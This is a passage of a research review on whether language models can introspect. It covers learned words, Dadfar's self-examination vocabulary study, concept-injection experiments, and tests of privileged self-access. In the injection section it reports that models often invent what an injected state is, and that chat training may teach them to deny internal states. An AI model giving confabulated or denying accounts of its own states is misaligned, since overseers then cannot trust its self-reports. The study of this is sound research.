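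It is less clear that "lack" is machine-only. With hindsight, a person could read "lack answer" as an answer that leaves things out. Part of the effect may come from putting any unusual word in that position. "Accurate", which the researchers chose as a starting word because it has nothing to do with length, cut Gemma's answers from 787 words to 597. But "record" left the number of sentences unchanged, so not every word has this effect. Asking people to guess what each synonym does and testing random words for comparison would provide better evidence.

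Still, the results are a reason not to judge labels by how they sound. Gemma's synonyms for the long-text word included "detailed", "lengthy" and "comprehensive", which most readers would accept. But asking for a "detailed" or "comprehensive" answer made Gemma's answers slightly shorter than usual, and "lengthy" closed only 13% of the gap. "Lack", which most readers would have rejected, did far better in its own test.

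### Where the test can mislead

"Detailed" could still be a good description despite its poor score. Gemma's normal answers are already almost 800 words long, so a request for detail may not change them much.

Research on soft prompts, which are also trained vectors in a model's input, shows that even a correct description can work much less well than the vector it describes. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to translate soft prompts into English. When they used the translations as prompts, the model's outputs scored 0.22 for overlap with the correct outputs, roughly 32% of the soft prompts' score. But the original, correct task instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so much of the shortfall must come from the difference between describing a task and being trained on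 it. Some translations were plainly wrong, however. One soft prompt for grading sentiment from "terrible" to "great" was translated as an instruction to pick out invitations and calls for retweets.

High scores can mislead too, as the 127% for wrong answers shows. The researchers built the training data by asking for answers that were factually wrong or fatally flawed, whereas Gemini's description asks for a random word or string of characters. That is a different behavior, but gibberish also counts as a wrong answer, and the judge rated these replies 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.6 for the training data and 7.8 for the learned word.

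Earlier work on soft prompts had already distinguished what a vector does from what it appears to mean. One way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Prompt Waywardness* that, for any text, there is a soft prompt that reads as that text and works almost as well as the best one. Kongsomjit and colleagues report that such readings are often misleading and sometimes contradict the task.

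More recent results are less discouraging. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts of one to three vectors to help a model find objects in specialized images, then replaced the vectors with their nearest words. On six of eight data sets, the words kept about a third of the improvement. On the other two, the model did worse with the words than with no soft prompt.

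The same researchers also trained ten vectors to make a small model add or multiply lists of numbers without written instructions, then asked the model what the vectors meant. When asked about the vectors alone, the model wrote fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. It often named the operation correctly when the vectors came before real numbers, as in training. This supports Hewitt and colleagues' decision to include the training sentence in their later questions. It may also help explain the bogus Ancient Greek in the "lack" experiment, where the question left that sentence out.

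However, the model could do a task well with a vector and still describe it wrongly. With the vectors for adding single digits, the model gave the right answer 96% of the time, but it most often misdescribed them as a request to continue a sequence. In the image experiments, the vectors also carried more information than their descriptions did. When the researchers moved both to a newer model, the vectors beat the descriptions on 18 of 20 data sets.

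Plug-in evaluation also compares only the model's answers. Hewitt and colleagues never compared the activations that a learned word and its description produce, and two prompts can shorten an answer through quite different internal states. A stricter test would find the direction in which the learned word shifts the model's activations, suppress that direction, and check whether the description also stops working. If "lack" still shortened answers, it would be doing so through a different mechanism, and would be a poor guide to what the learned word does inside the model.

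## Words models choose when told to examine their own processing

In *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), Dadfar, an independent researcher, had two open models examine their own processing at length and counted certain words in what they wrote. Dadfar then compared the counts with measurements of the models' activations, which plug-in evaluation does not look at. Several counts rose and fell with these measurements, and Dadfar concluded that a model's self-reports can reliably track its internal states under the right conditions. The statistics support a weaker conclusion, but this is the most direct test so far of whether the words a model picks for itself vary with its activations.

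### A thousand observations

The prompt calls for 1,000 numbered "pulls" in one reply, each of which "examines your own processing". It contains no other definition of a pull. The model should examine what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", without answering it, and "invent vocabulary for what you find, if anything". By the last pull, it should choose one word for what happens, or no word.

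Dadfar thinks that a model answers a short question about its inner workings with a stock reply learned in training, and can't keep up such replies for 1,000 steps. This is plausible, but Dadfar reports no comparison between long and short replies. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, began by reporting "a brief pause in my processing", which it named "Cerebral Hiccup". A language model runs through the same layers for every token, so it is unclear what such a pause could be.

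The neutral version of the prompt leaves open whether there is anything to find ("Something activates. Or nothing does."). A deflationary version describes the model as "statistical pattern-matching with no interiority". Dadfar first tried the method in 145 runs on three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking. All 34 final words from the neutral prompt suggested experience, such as "wondering" and "presence". Of the 37 final words from the deflationary prompt, 91% were mechanical, and "process" was common. However, the deflationary prompt itself uses mechanical language, so these words may reflect its tone more than anything the model found.

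Dadfar also checked whether the format alone produces such words. Ten sessions used a prompt for 1,500 numbered observations of a forest at dawn. The final words included "moss" and "dew", and no introspective vocabulary appeared.

### Turning a run into numbers

Outsiders can't see the activations of commercial models, so Dadfar used Llama 70B and Qwen 2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for the main experiments. Dadfar grouped words from the models' self-examinations into families and counted how often each family's words appeared in each run. In Llama, the "loop" family also includes "recursive", "circular", "iteration" and "cyclical". The "surge" family includes "intensify" and "crescendo", and the "shimmer" family includes "flicker", "glimmer" and "waver". In Qwen, the families are "mirror" (with "reflect" and "reflection"), "expand" and "resonance".

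Dadfar recorded the activation for every token at one early layer, which was layer 5 of 80 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. Most of the measurements use only the activation's norm, which is the length of the vector. A run then becomes a series of lengths, one per token, and four measurements of this series matter for the results:

- Maximum norm is the greatest length in the run.
- Norm variability is the standard deviation of the lengths, or how widely they spread around their average.
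- Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each length and the one just before it. It is high if similar lengths tend to follow each other.
- Low-frequency spectral power is the strength of slow rises and falls over the run.

Dadfar paired "loop" with the lag-1 autocorrelation of activation lengths because looping suggests repetition. But this measures smoothness more than repetition. The lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1, even though no value repeats. The lengths 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 loop perfectly but have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −1. Two activations of the same length can also point in different directions, so a high autocorrelation doesn't show that the model has returned to an earlier state.

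### The correlations and the descriptive controls

In 50 runs of Llama without steering, runs with more "loop" words had higher autocorrelation. The correlation was 0.44, so the word count accounts for about 19% (0.44²) of the variation in autocorrelation between runs. The correlation fell to 0.38 without outliers, and to 0.36 when Dadfar used ranks instead of raw numbers.

Dadfar then tested whether the words go with these activations in any text. As a control, Llama wrote 25 descriptions of things like roller coasters, knitting and motorway interchanges. These contained about nine times as many "loop" words as the self-examinations (39 per text, against 4.4), but the number of "loop" words had a correlation of only 0.05 with autocorrelation. Dadfar concluded that "loop" words correlate with autocorrelation only when the model examines itself.

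"Surge" failed the same control. Its correlation with maximum norm was 0.44 in self-examination and 0.60 in texts about subjects such as ocean waves and financial markets. Dadfar accepts that this link is not specific to self-examination.

The correlations were higher in Qwen. All three became weak in descriptive text, even though Qwen used the words more often there. "Mirror" words appeared 206 times per descriptive text, compared with 71 in self-examination.

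But a correlation can be statistically significant in one group and not in another without the two being reliably different. Dadfar didn't compare them directly. The published figures are enough to do so with a standard test, Fisher's z, which transforms each correlation r and divides the difference by its expected sampling error:

z = (artanh r₁ − artanh r₂) / √( 1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3) )

For "loop", with 50 runs and 25 descriptive texts, this gives:

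z = (0.472 − 0.050) / √( 1/47 + 1/22 ) = 0.422 / 0.258 ≈ 1.6

If the true correlations were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time (p ≈ 0.10). The usual threshold is 5%, so the data don't establish that the correlation for "loop" is different in self-examination.

| Model | Word family | Measurement | Self-examination | Descriptive text | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
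| Llama | Loop | Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| Llama | Surge | Maximum norm | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.9 | 0.39 |
| Qwen | Mirror | Low-frequency power | 0.62 | −0.09 | 3.2 | 0.002 |
| Qwen | Expand | Low-frequency power | 0.58 | −0.14 | 3.1 | 0.002 |
| Qwen | Resonance | Maximum norm | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.7 | 0.09 |

The test is approximate because word counts are rarely normally distributed, and because the 25 descriptive texts cover only five topics per word family and so aren't fully independent.

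The control for "loop" was also too small. It needed to detect a correlation of 0.44, but its 25 texts gave only about a 60% chance of doing so. Dadfar notes that the observed correlation of 0.05 is far below 0.53, the smallest correlation that 25 texts have an 80% chance of detecting. However, a result of 0.05 is compatible with true correlations from about −0.35 to 0.44.

The difference for "mirror" is much more convincing, and its correlation in self-examination barely changes when computed from ranks (0.57). The correlations for "expand" and "resonance" drop to 0.30 and 0.31 when computed from ranks, so a few extreme runs probably account for much of their original size.

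### Other explanations for the correlations

Dadfar counted the words from each family in a run without adjusting for the run's length. Longer runs tend to contain more words of every kind, and length might affect the activation measurements too. Dadfar replies that length is part of the effect, since a model that examines itself more deeply writes more. This assumes that the writing reflects real self-examination, which is the question at issue.

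Dadfar's other, better reply is that the descriptive texts were longer and contained more "loop" words, so if length caused the correlation, it should have appeared there too. But length can only produce a correlation among texts that differ in length, however long they are on average. If the 25 descriptive texts were all about equally long, length couldn't produce a correlation among them, even if it did in the self-examinations. Dadfar adjusted the descriptive result for "surge" for length, which hardly changed it (from 0.60 to 0.58), but reports no such adjustment for "loop" in self-examination.

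Dadfar also tested ten common words, such as "the" and "system", as controls. The count of "pull" correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as high as the 0.44 for "loop". Dadfar explains that "pull" tracks the output by design because it labels the steps. But then autocorrelation may depend on how the model laid out its reply, and the layout could also affect how often "loop" appears.

Length is a less likely explanation for the correlation with "mirror". Low-frequency power rises with length, and in Llama even "the" correlated with it at 0.65. But after Dadfar divided the power by the number of tokens, the correlations for all control words in Qwen fell below 0.13, while the one for "mirror" stayed at 0.60.

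A more basic problem is that a model computes its activations from the text, including the words it has just written. At such an early layer, the activations probably still depend heavily on the current word and its neighbours. A run that keeps repeating a heading like "Self-Reference Loop" might have smoother activations because its text is repetitive. The words would then be affecting the measurement, and the model would not need access to its own state to choose them. Dadfar seems to accept this kind of explanation for "surge". A researcher could test it for "mirror" by having a different model read Qwen's finished text. If the counts of "mirror" predicted that model's activations equally well, the correlation would be no evidence that Qwen monitors itself. Experiments that plant a known state avoid the problem. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), small models given a planted pain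 state almost never named it as pain.

The correlations also compare whole runs, so they don't show that Llama writes "loop" at the moments when its autocorrelation is high. Dadfar acknowledges this and suggests comparing passages within a run, which would rule out explanations based on differences between runs. The public archive for *When Models Examine Themselves* includes data and scripts, so others could do this too. There doesn't seem to be a published replication or critique yet.

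### How much freedom the analysis left

Dadfar chose the words in each family and the measurement paired with it, but did not publicly commit to these choices before seeing the data (preregistration). Dadfar says that the families came from the earlier study of commercial models, before any activations were recorded, and that the pairings followed from the words' meanings. But the paper's methods section describes the families as clusters of terms that emerged in the open models' own runs.

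The pairings are also not obvious from the words' meanings. For example, "mirror" does not suggest slow changes in the length of a vector. Qwen also wrote "loop" when it examined itself, but Dadfar reports no correlation between the word and autocorrelation in Qwen, so the main Llama result has not been shown to carry over. Dadfar regards the Qwen experiment as a replication because words tracked activations in both models, though the words and measurements differed.

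Dadfar corrected for nine tests, and all nine remained significant. But five word families for Llama and six measurements make 30 possible pairs. With the simplest correction for 30 tests, the p-value for "loop" would rise from 0.002 to 0.06. The correlation for "mirror" would pass even a much stricter correction, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Still, a reader who learned that Qwen had written "mirror" many times could not have guessed what was happening in its activations. Even a real correlation of this kind would make "mirror" an indicator of a state rather than a name for it.

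### The "glint" direction

Dadfar also looked for a direction that separates self-examination from description. He or she started with the word "glint", which had appeared occasionally but consistently in the commercial models' self-examinations. Dadfar asked Llama 3.1 8B to examine its processing and "report any glints", and separately to describe light glinting off a lake at sunrise. The direction is the average activation at the word "glint" in the first kind of text minus the average in the second.

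Activations within each group were very similar (cosine similarities of 0.96 and 0.97), while the similarity between the groups was only 0.53. However, glints are "moments of recognition or activation" in the first prompt and reflections of light in the second. A model that handles word meanings well should represent these two meanings differently, whether or not it examines itself.

The direction generalised beyond the word. Dadfar tried it on 20 new prompts about the model's own processing and 20 about other subjects, such as freezing water, and it separated the two groups almost completely. The only overlap came from a prompt about computer processor architecture, which Dadfar attributes to the prompt's frequent use of "processing". This suggests the direction partly tracks vocabulary or topic.

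Dadfar then steered Llama 70B with the direction. In 200 runs, half of them steered, steering increased the number of introspective words per 1,000 characters from 13.8 to 16.6 with the neutral prompt and from 10.5 to 13.6 with the deflationary one. Changing the prompt had about twice the effect of steering. Dadfar takes this as a sign of a "permission gate" that lets through more or less self-examination depending on the context.

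A simpler possibility is that Dadfar's neutral prompt moves a model towards a more literary voice, and that the "glint" direction pushes it further the same way. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models drift away from their usual assistant persona when pressed to reflect on their own processes or describe their experience. Dadfar cites this work but compared the "glint" direction only with a known direction for refusing requests, not with the one for the assistant persona. Five random directions left the smaller Llama's prose dry and analytical, so the effect depends on the direction. A direction that separates poetic from plain writing would have been a stronger control.

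It is also unclear what the steering did inside the model. Dadfar took the direction from the last layer but added it at an early one (layer 2 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 5 of 80 in the 70B model). Layers add to a shared running total, so a direction can keep some of its meaning from one layer to another, but this isn't guaranteed. The paper describes how to obtain the direction only for the 8B model, though the 70B model must have needed a separate one because its activations have twice as many entries.

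The steering vector was also large. Its length was 2.5 or 2.6, while the longest activation at layer 5 averaged about 3.0 in the descriptive texts about electrical surges. At a strength of 3.5, the text began to break down.

These problems affect the result for "shimmer", which was absent from Llama's unsteered runs. Across 70 pairs of runs, one steered and one unsteered, the increase in "shimmer" words had a correlation of 0.36 with the increase in norm variability. Most pairs showed little or no change in "shimmer" words, so the result depends on a minority of them, though removing outliers raised the correlation to 0.43.

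Dadfar says this closes the causal loop, since steering raises variability and variability predicts "shimmer". But Dadfar measured the lengths at the same layer where the steering vector was added, and doesn't say whether they were recorded before or after the addition. If they were recorded after, adding the vector would change them by arithmetic alone. If they were recorded before, steering could affect them only through the text it caused the model to write. Dadfar also lists "shimmer" among the words whose correlation vanished in descriptive text, but reports no descriptive control for it.

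### A similar study with ratings

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked models for numbers instead of words. They had eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, hold ten-turn conversations on 100 topics. At every turn they separately asked each model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared the ratings with directions they had made for the same four states by averaging activations.

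The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. For each increase of one standard deviation in a state measured before the question, the rating rose by 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the state. For the same increase measured after the question, at the start of the answer, the rating rose by 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations. The question shifted the measured state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the model's previous reply.

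Dadfar's prompt involves 1,000 steps of self-examination, a much longer intervention than a single question. Even if "loop" tracks some state during those steps, the exercise may create that state, which may not reflect how the model processes an ordinary request.

Martorell and Bianchi also checked whether each rating tracked its own state better than the other three. It did in 9 of 32 cases, and chance would give 8. Steering a model along a state's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 cases, so the ratings do draw on these directions, but not very specifically. Dadfar doesn't report a full comparison of this kind, which would show whether "loop" predicts autocorrelation better than "surge" or "void" does.

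The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model. This suggests that a closer control for Dadfar's study than essays about roller coasters would be to have a model write 1,000 observations of how another system processes "what are you?". If "loop" tracked autocorrelation there too, the correlation would come from writing about minds and machines rather than from the model examining itself.

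### Why different models write "shimmer"

In the first part of Dadfar's study, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all used words such as "shimmer", "pulse", "resonance", "loop" and "fold". Dadfar argues that this shared vocabulary can't come from their training text, because different companies use different text, which should lead to different words.

But different models overuse many of the same words in ordinary fiction. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared the creative writing of 67 models with human text and listed each model's 120 most overused words. "Flicker", which belongs to Dadfar's "shimmer" family, was on 94% of the lists. "Glint", the word behind the steering direction, was on 68.7%. In stories by Gemma-3-12B, "shimmered" was 2,882 times as common as in human text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) gives "a shimmer of light" as an example of the sensory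 clichés that models repeat.

Models also share some word habits and differ on others when they write poems. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports that every model it sampled used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, but "plea" was common only in the Gemma 3 models. So word habits can explain why Llama and Qwen share some introspective words and differ on others, without appeal to what each found inside itself.

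Models agree on whole ideas too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, they mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that the replies form two groups, along with much of the paper's other evidence, but they don't dispute that the river is common. In their own test of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of 750 replies compared time to a river, while only 13.6% mentioned a weaver. This agreement between models from competing companies doesn't show that each model examined time and reached the comparison independently. People have compared time to a river for centuries, and models learn from what people write.

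*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) makes the same argument as Dadfar with a different measurement. Berg and colleagues told seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to focus on their own focus, then asked each to describe its state in five adjectives. The answers had an average similarity in meaning of 0.657, compared with 0.587 to 0.628 in three control conditions, including one where the models wrote about the Roman Empire. Berg and colleagues see this as a sign that the models settle into a shared state.

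The difference is small, and the tiny p-values make it look more certain than it is because they treat 9,591 pairs of answers as independent, when all the pairs come from about 139 answers. The average also includes pairs from the same model, so it doesn't measure only agreement between models. The instruction uses the word "focus" three times and mentions "the present state", which could lead any model towards similar adjectives. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that models might be drawing on human descriptions of introspection in their training text.

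Shared clichés can't fully explain these word choices. Dadfar found no "shimmer" in models' descriptions of a forest at dawn, where the word would fit easily, so the request for self-examination must also matter. Most likely, it prompts models to write the way people write about meditation, consciousness and fictional machines, and different models choose similar words because they were trained on similar text. Comparing the self-examinations with human writing about introspection, instead of with descriptions of forests, would test this explanation. If people use "shimmer" and "resonance" just as often when writing about their own minds, agreement between models on these words is not evidence of a shared internal state.

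### The coined words

The prompt invites models to invent vocabulary, and the models did coin new terms. With steering, Llama 8B produced "cerebroflux", "nexarion" and "echoflux". With the deflationary prompt, Llama 70B used "LinguaTrigger" and "SyntaxMatrix". But Dadfar tested only families of ordinary English words and did not check whether any of the coined terms corresponded to anything in the activations.

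Some of the coinages probably mean very little. When Dadfar subtracted the "glint" direction from Llama 8B's activations instead of adding it, the model invented 181 terms in one fragmented, incoherent text. Many of the more readable terms combine familiar pieces in the style of science fiction or software documentation. "SyntaxMatrix" would sound just as plausible if the model had nothing like a syntax matrix.

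Dadfar's method would also have trouble testing invented words, because a correlation across 50 runs requires a word that appears in many of them, and an invented word may appear in only one. A researcher could instead give "echoflux" to fresh copies of the model, with the passage that introduced it, and ask them to mark where it applies in new text. If the copies agreed, the researcher could then look for an activation pattern that distinguishes the passages they marked, and check it on passages none of them had seen.

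## Whether a model's reports depend on the states they describe

Dadfar's correlations don't show whether an internal state led Llama to write "loop" or whether writing "loop" repeatedly produced the state. A word can name a state only if the state helps cause the model to use it, and a report can be accurate without being caused that way. A chatbot that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it learned the phrase in training and would write it whatever was happening in its layers. To test whether a report depends on a state, a researcher has to change the state, keep the text the same and see whether the report changes.

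### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether the reports of Anthropic's Claude models depend on their internal states, using a form of steering called concept injection. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same request with other words. The test prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activations from just before the question to the end of the answer. The prompt was the same on every trial, so the model could not tell from it whether the vector had been added.

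An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect a thought. Opus 4.1 therefore missed most injections, but its claim to detect a thought was evidence that an injection had occurred.

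Steering makes a model write about the injected concept, so it matters whether the model claims to detect the concept before or after mentioning it. In one answer, Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and then reported a thought about amphitheaters. Anyone reading the answer could have drawn the same conclusion. When the claim comes first, the model can't have inferred the injection from a word it had already written.

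The model detected injected concepts most reliably when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers. After injections in later layers, it sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting anything unusual. It usually did not report weak injections, and very strong ones made the concept dominate the answer. After one injection of "ocean", the model said it did not detect an injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm".

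Lindsey tested whether the vectors just make a model say yes by injecting them during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. But the wording of the question mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers hinted at the right concept.

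Even the successful reports contain much that nobody has checked. After a researcher injected "poetry", Opus 4.1 wrote of how "meaning can shift and shimmer between the lines". The word "shimmer" appeared because of the injection. The experiment supports the claim that something was there and that it concerned poetry, but not the description of what it was like.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also added the vector for that word to the activations before the reply, the model more often said that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Adding the vector afterwards didn't have this effect, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activations, even though the reason it gave didn't describe what had happened.

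### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of usable answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model reported one in the control runs (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%.

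Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses tended to name common, concrete, pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual but not what it is. They think that when a model names the concept correctly, it does so because steering pushes it towards the word. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* uses the term "causal bypassing" for the general problem that an intervention can cause a correct report without going through the state that the report describes.

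The timing fits this view, since Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answers, while correct names came 15 to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald also tried stopping the injection before the answer began. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less when the injection was at layer 50 or later. Mentions did not drop significantly for injections at layers 20 to 40, which include the layer where Qwen detected injections best. In that range, at least, the right name did not depend on steering during the answer. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of the concept can remain in the model's stored activations and influence its words without the model having recognised them. That is possible, but the many "apples" show only what a model does when it can't identify a concept, and don't rule out that it sometimes can.

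*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the separation with evidence that detecting an injected thought and naming it rely on largely different layers in Gemma3-27B. The model has features that promote "no" as the default answer, and an injection can suppress them. In the version of Gemma without chat training, answers reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to distinguish these cases first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers. Neologism learning also borrows from this method.

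A model's denial that it has a particular internal state can also be misleading. When the researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts.

### How much of it is a bias towards "yes"?

Smaller models can pass the yes-or-no test because an injection makes them more likely to answer "yes" even to unrelated questions. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a strong injection at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the question was about injected thoughts, and by 3.22 for questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two effects had a correlation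 of 0.999.

Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias of this kind in Qwen3-235B, but they did find one for questions that resembled the original. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At a layer where these rates clearly differed, it still claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, but it reported injected thoughts more often.

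A better test is to ask the model where the injection is, since a general preference for "yes" can't help it answer correctly. Hahami and colleagues gave the same small Llama ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked which one. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, though only for injections in early layers.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a concept's vector at one of ten single tokens and asked models which one, allowing "none" as an answer. Three open models found the right token 44% to 66% of the time on average. These figures are for 100 of the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so they are probably higher than for concepts in general. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below chance, which suggests that the models weren't reacting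 to just any disturbance. Zou and colleagues also traced the answer to one or two attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from other tokens. When they redirected those heads to a different token, the models most often reported that token instead. This is good evidence that an internal state causes the report, but the models reported only a position and weren't asked to describe what was there.

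### An odd thought or an odd prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that these experiments still fall short of introspection. For a report to count as introspection, they require that it draw on something unavailable from the input (privileged access) and that the model represent the state as its own. If a circuit printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector was unusually long, its reports would be accurate, but it need not represent anything about the model's own processing.

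In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated them with a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations alone but begins the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "You can't stop thinking about sushi". They then asked whether there had been an injection. Two of the models answered as follows:

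| Model | Claimed an injection, ordinary prompt | Claimed an injection, vector added | Claimed an injection, gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |

Gemma reported an injection far more often when the prompt described it as obsessed than when its activations had been altered. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a general sensitivity to anything irregular. The explanation could also be simpler, since a model told that it can't stop thinking about sushi may answer as if that were true, particularly when "prompt manipulation" isn't one of the possible answers.

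They therefore added that option. With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B called a real injection an injection 40% of the time and a prompt manipulation 38% of the time. It called a gaslight prompt an injection only 17% of the time, so it could distinguish the two to some extent, but not reliably.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. Under either definition, a general ability to detect anomalies is a poor basis for a vocabulary, because it could help a model use "odd" reliably but not choose between "loop" and "surge".

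### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Another kind of test compares a model with an outside observer, without changing the model's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early positive result by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model was more accurate than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. The survey also describes a negative result by Song, Hu and Mahowald, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

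Binder's result can be explained without self-examination. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could compute what it would answer in the situation and then identify the property in question from that answer. The model has an advantage because an observer with different parameters can't run that computation, but this advantage doesn't require the model to represent its own states.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models know their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Earlier work counted it as introspection when a model correctly guessed its temperature from a sentence it had just written. Song and colleagues compare this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. They want to reserve the word "introspection"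 for a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

In one study, four models from OpenAI and Google were asked to write a factual, plain or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, across the whole range of actual temperatures. In a second study, which used only low and high temperatures, the models' judgments of their own temperature were no better than chance, and no better than the judgments of other models that saw the prompt and the sentence.

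Temperature is hard for a model to detect, however, because it takes effect after the last layer, when the program picks a token, and so isn't part of the activations that lead to that token. A model could detect it only indirectly, for example by comparing the tokens it predicted with the ones that appeared. The result is good evidence that models guess the temperature from the style of their own text, but weak evidence about whether they can report states that their activations contain.

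Singh and colleagues examined two tests that do use activations, and found that a model could pass both using the input alone. In one test, researchers had sorted sentences about right and wrong behaviour into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. The model had then learned from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues repeated this with groups based on an arbitrary direction, made by shuffling the labels used to train a probe. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

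The other test concerned conflicts between what a model knows and what its prompt claims, for example that Rome is the capital of France. Researchers had measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer and divided the scores into three groups. Two large models predicted the right group 42% to 54% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50% to 57%. The classifier had many more training examples than the models, but the comparison still shows that this accuracy is possible without looking inside the model.

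Singh and colleagues single out work by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options, such as refrigerators or holidays, using randomly assigned weights for their features. The training examples never stated the weights. When the model was asked in a separate conversation how much each feature mattered, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that actually drove its choices. Models without this training couldn't guess the weights. The reports therefore depend on something the model learned, though this might be a stored fact about its preferences rather than the process that makes each choice.

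### What this means for a coined word

The three main accounts of where self-reports come from lead to different predictions about a new term like "echoflux", which Llama 8B coined in Dadfar's study.

If a model monitors its own states, one of those states should cause it to use the word it coined. Inducing that state in a new conversation, where the word is available to the model, should make the model use the word again, and suppressing the state should stop it from doing so, even with the same prompt. The word could apply only to states that the model can report, which may be a small part of its states. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes research at Anthropic that found a reportable part of a model's representations in a band of intermediate layers.

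If the model infers its state from what it has written, its use of "echoflux" should depend on visible features of the text, such as repetition. Another model that read the same transcript and knew how the first one had used the word should be able to apply it equally well. The word might then usefully describe the text, but it wouldn't give people any information they couldn't get by reading.

The third account is that models have learned how people and machines talk about minds. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "self-narration". This account predicts that a model's use of "echoflux" will depend mainly on the request and the style of the conversation, and that the model will produce such words just as readily for an imaginary machine. Before chat training, Gemma behaved much like this, reporting thoughts at the same rate with and without injections.

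A model's answer can be partly based on its internal state and partly made up. Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that models detect something unusual and then invent what it is, which they compare to an influential 1977 account of how people explain their own behaviour. A word coined this way would indicate when something unusual was happening, but the choice of word would be arbitrary, as "apple" was.

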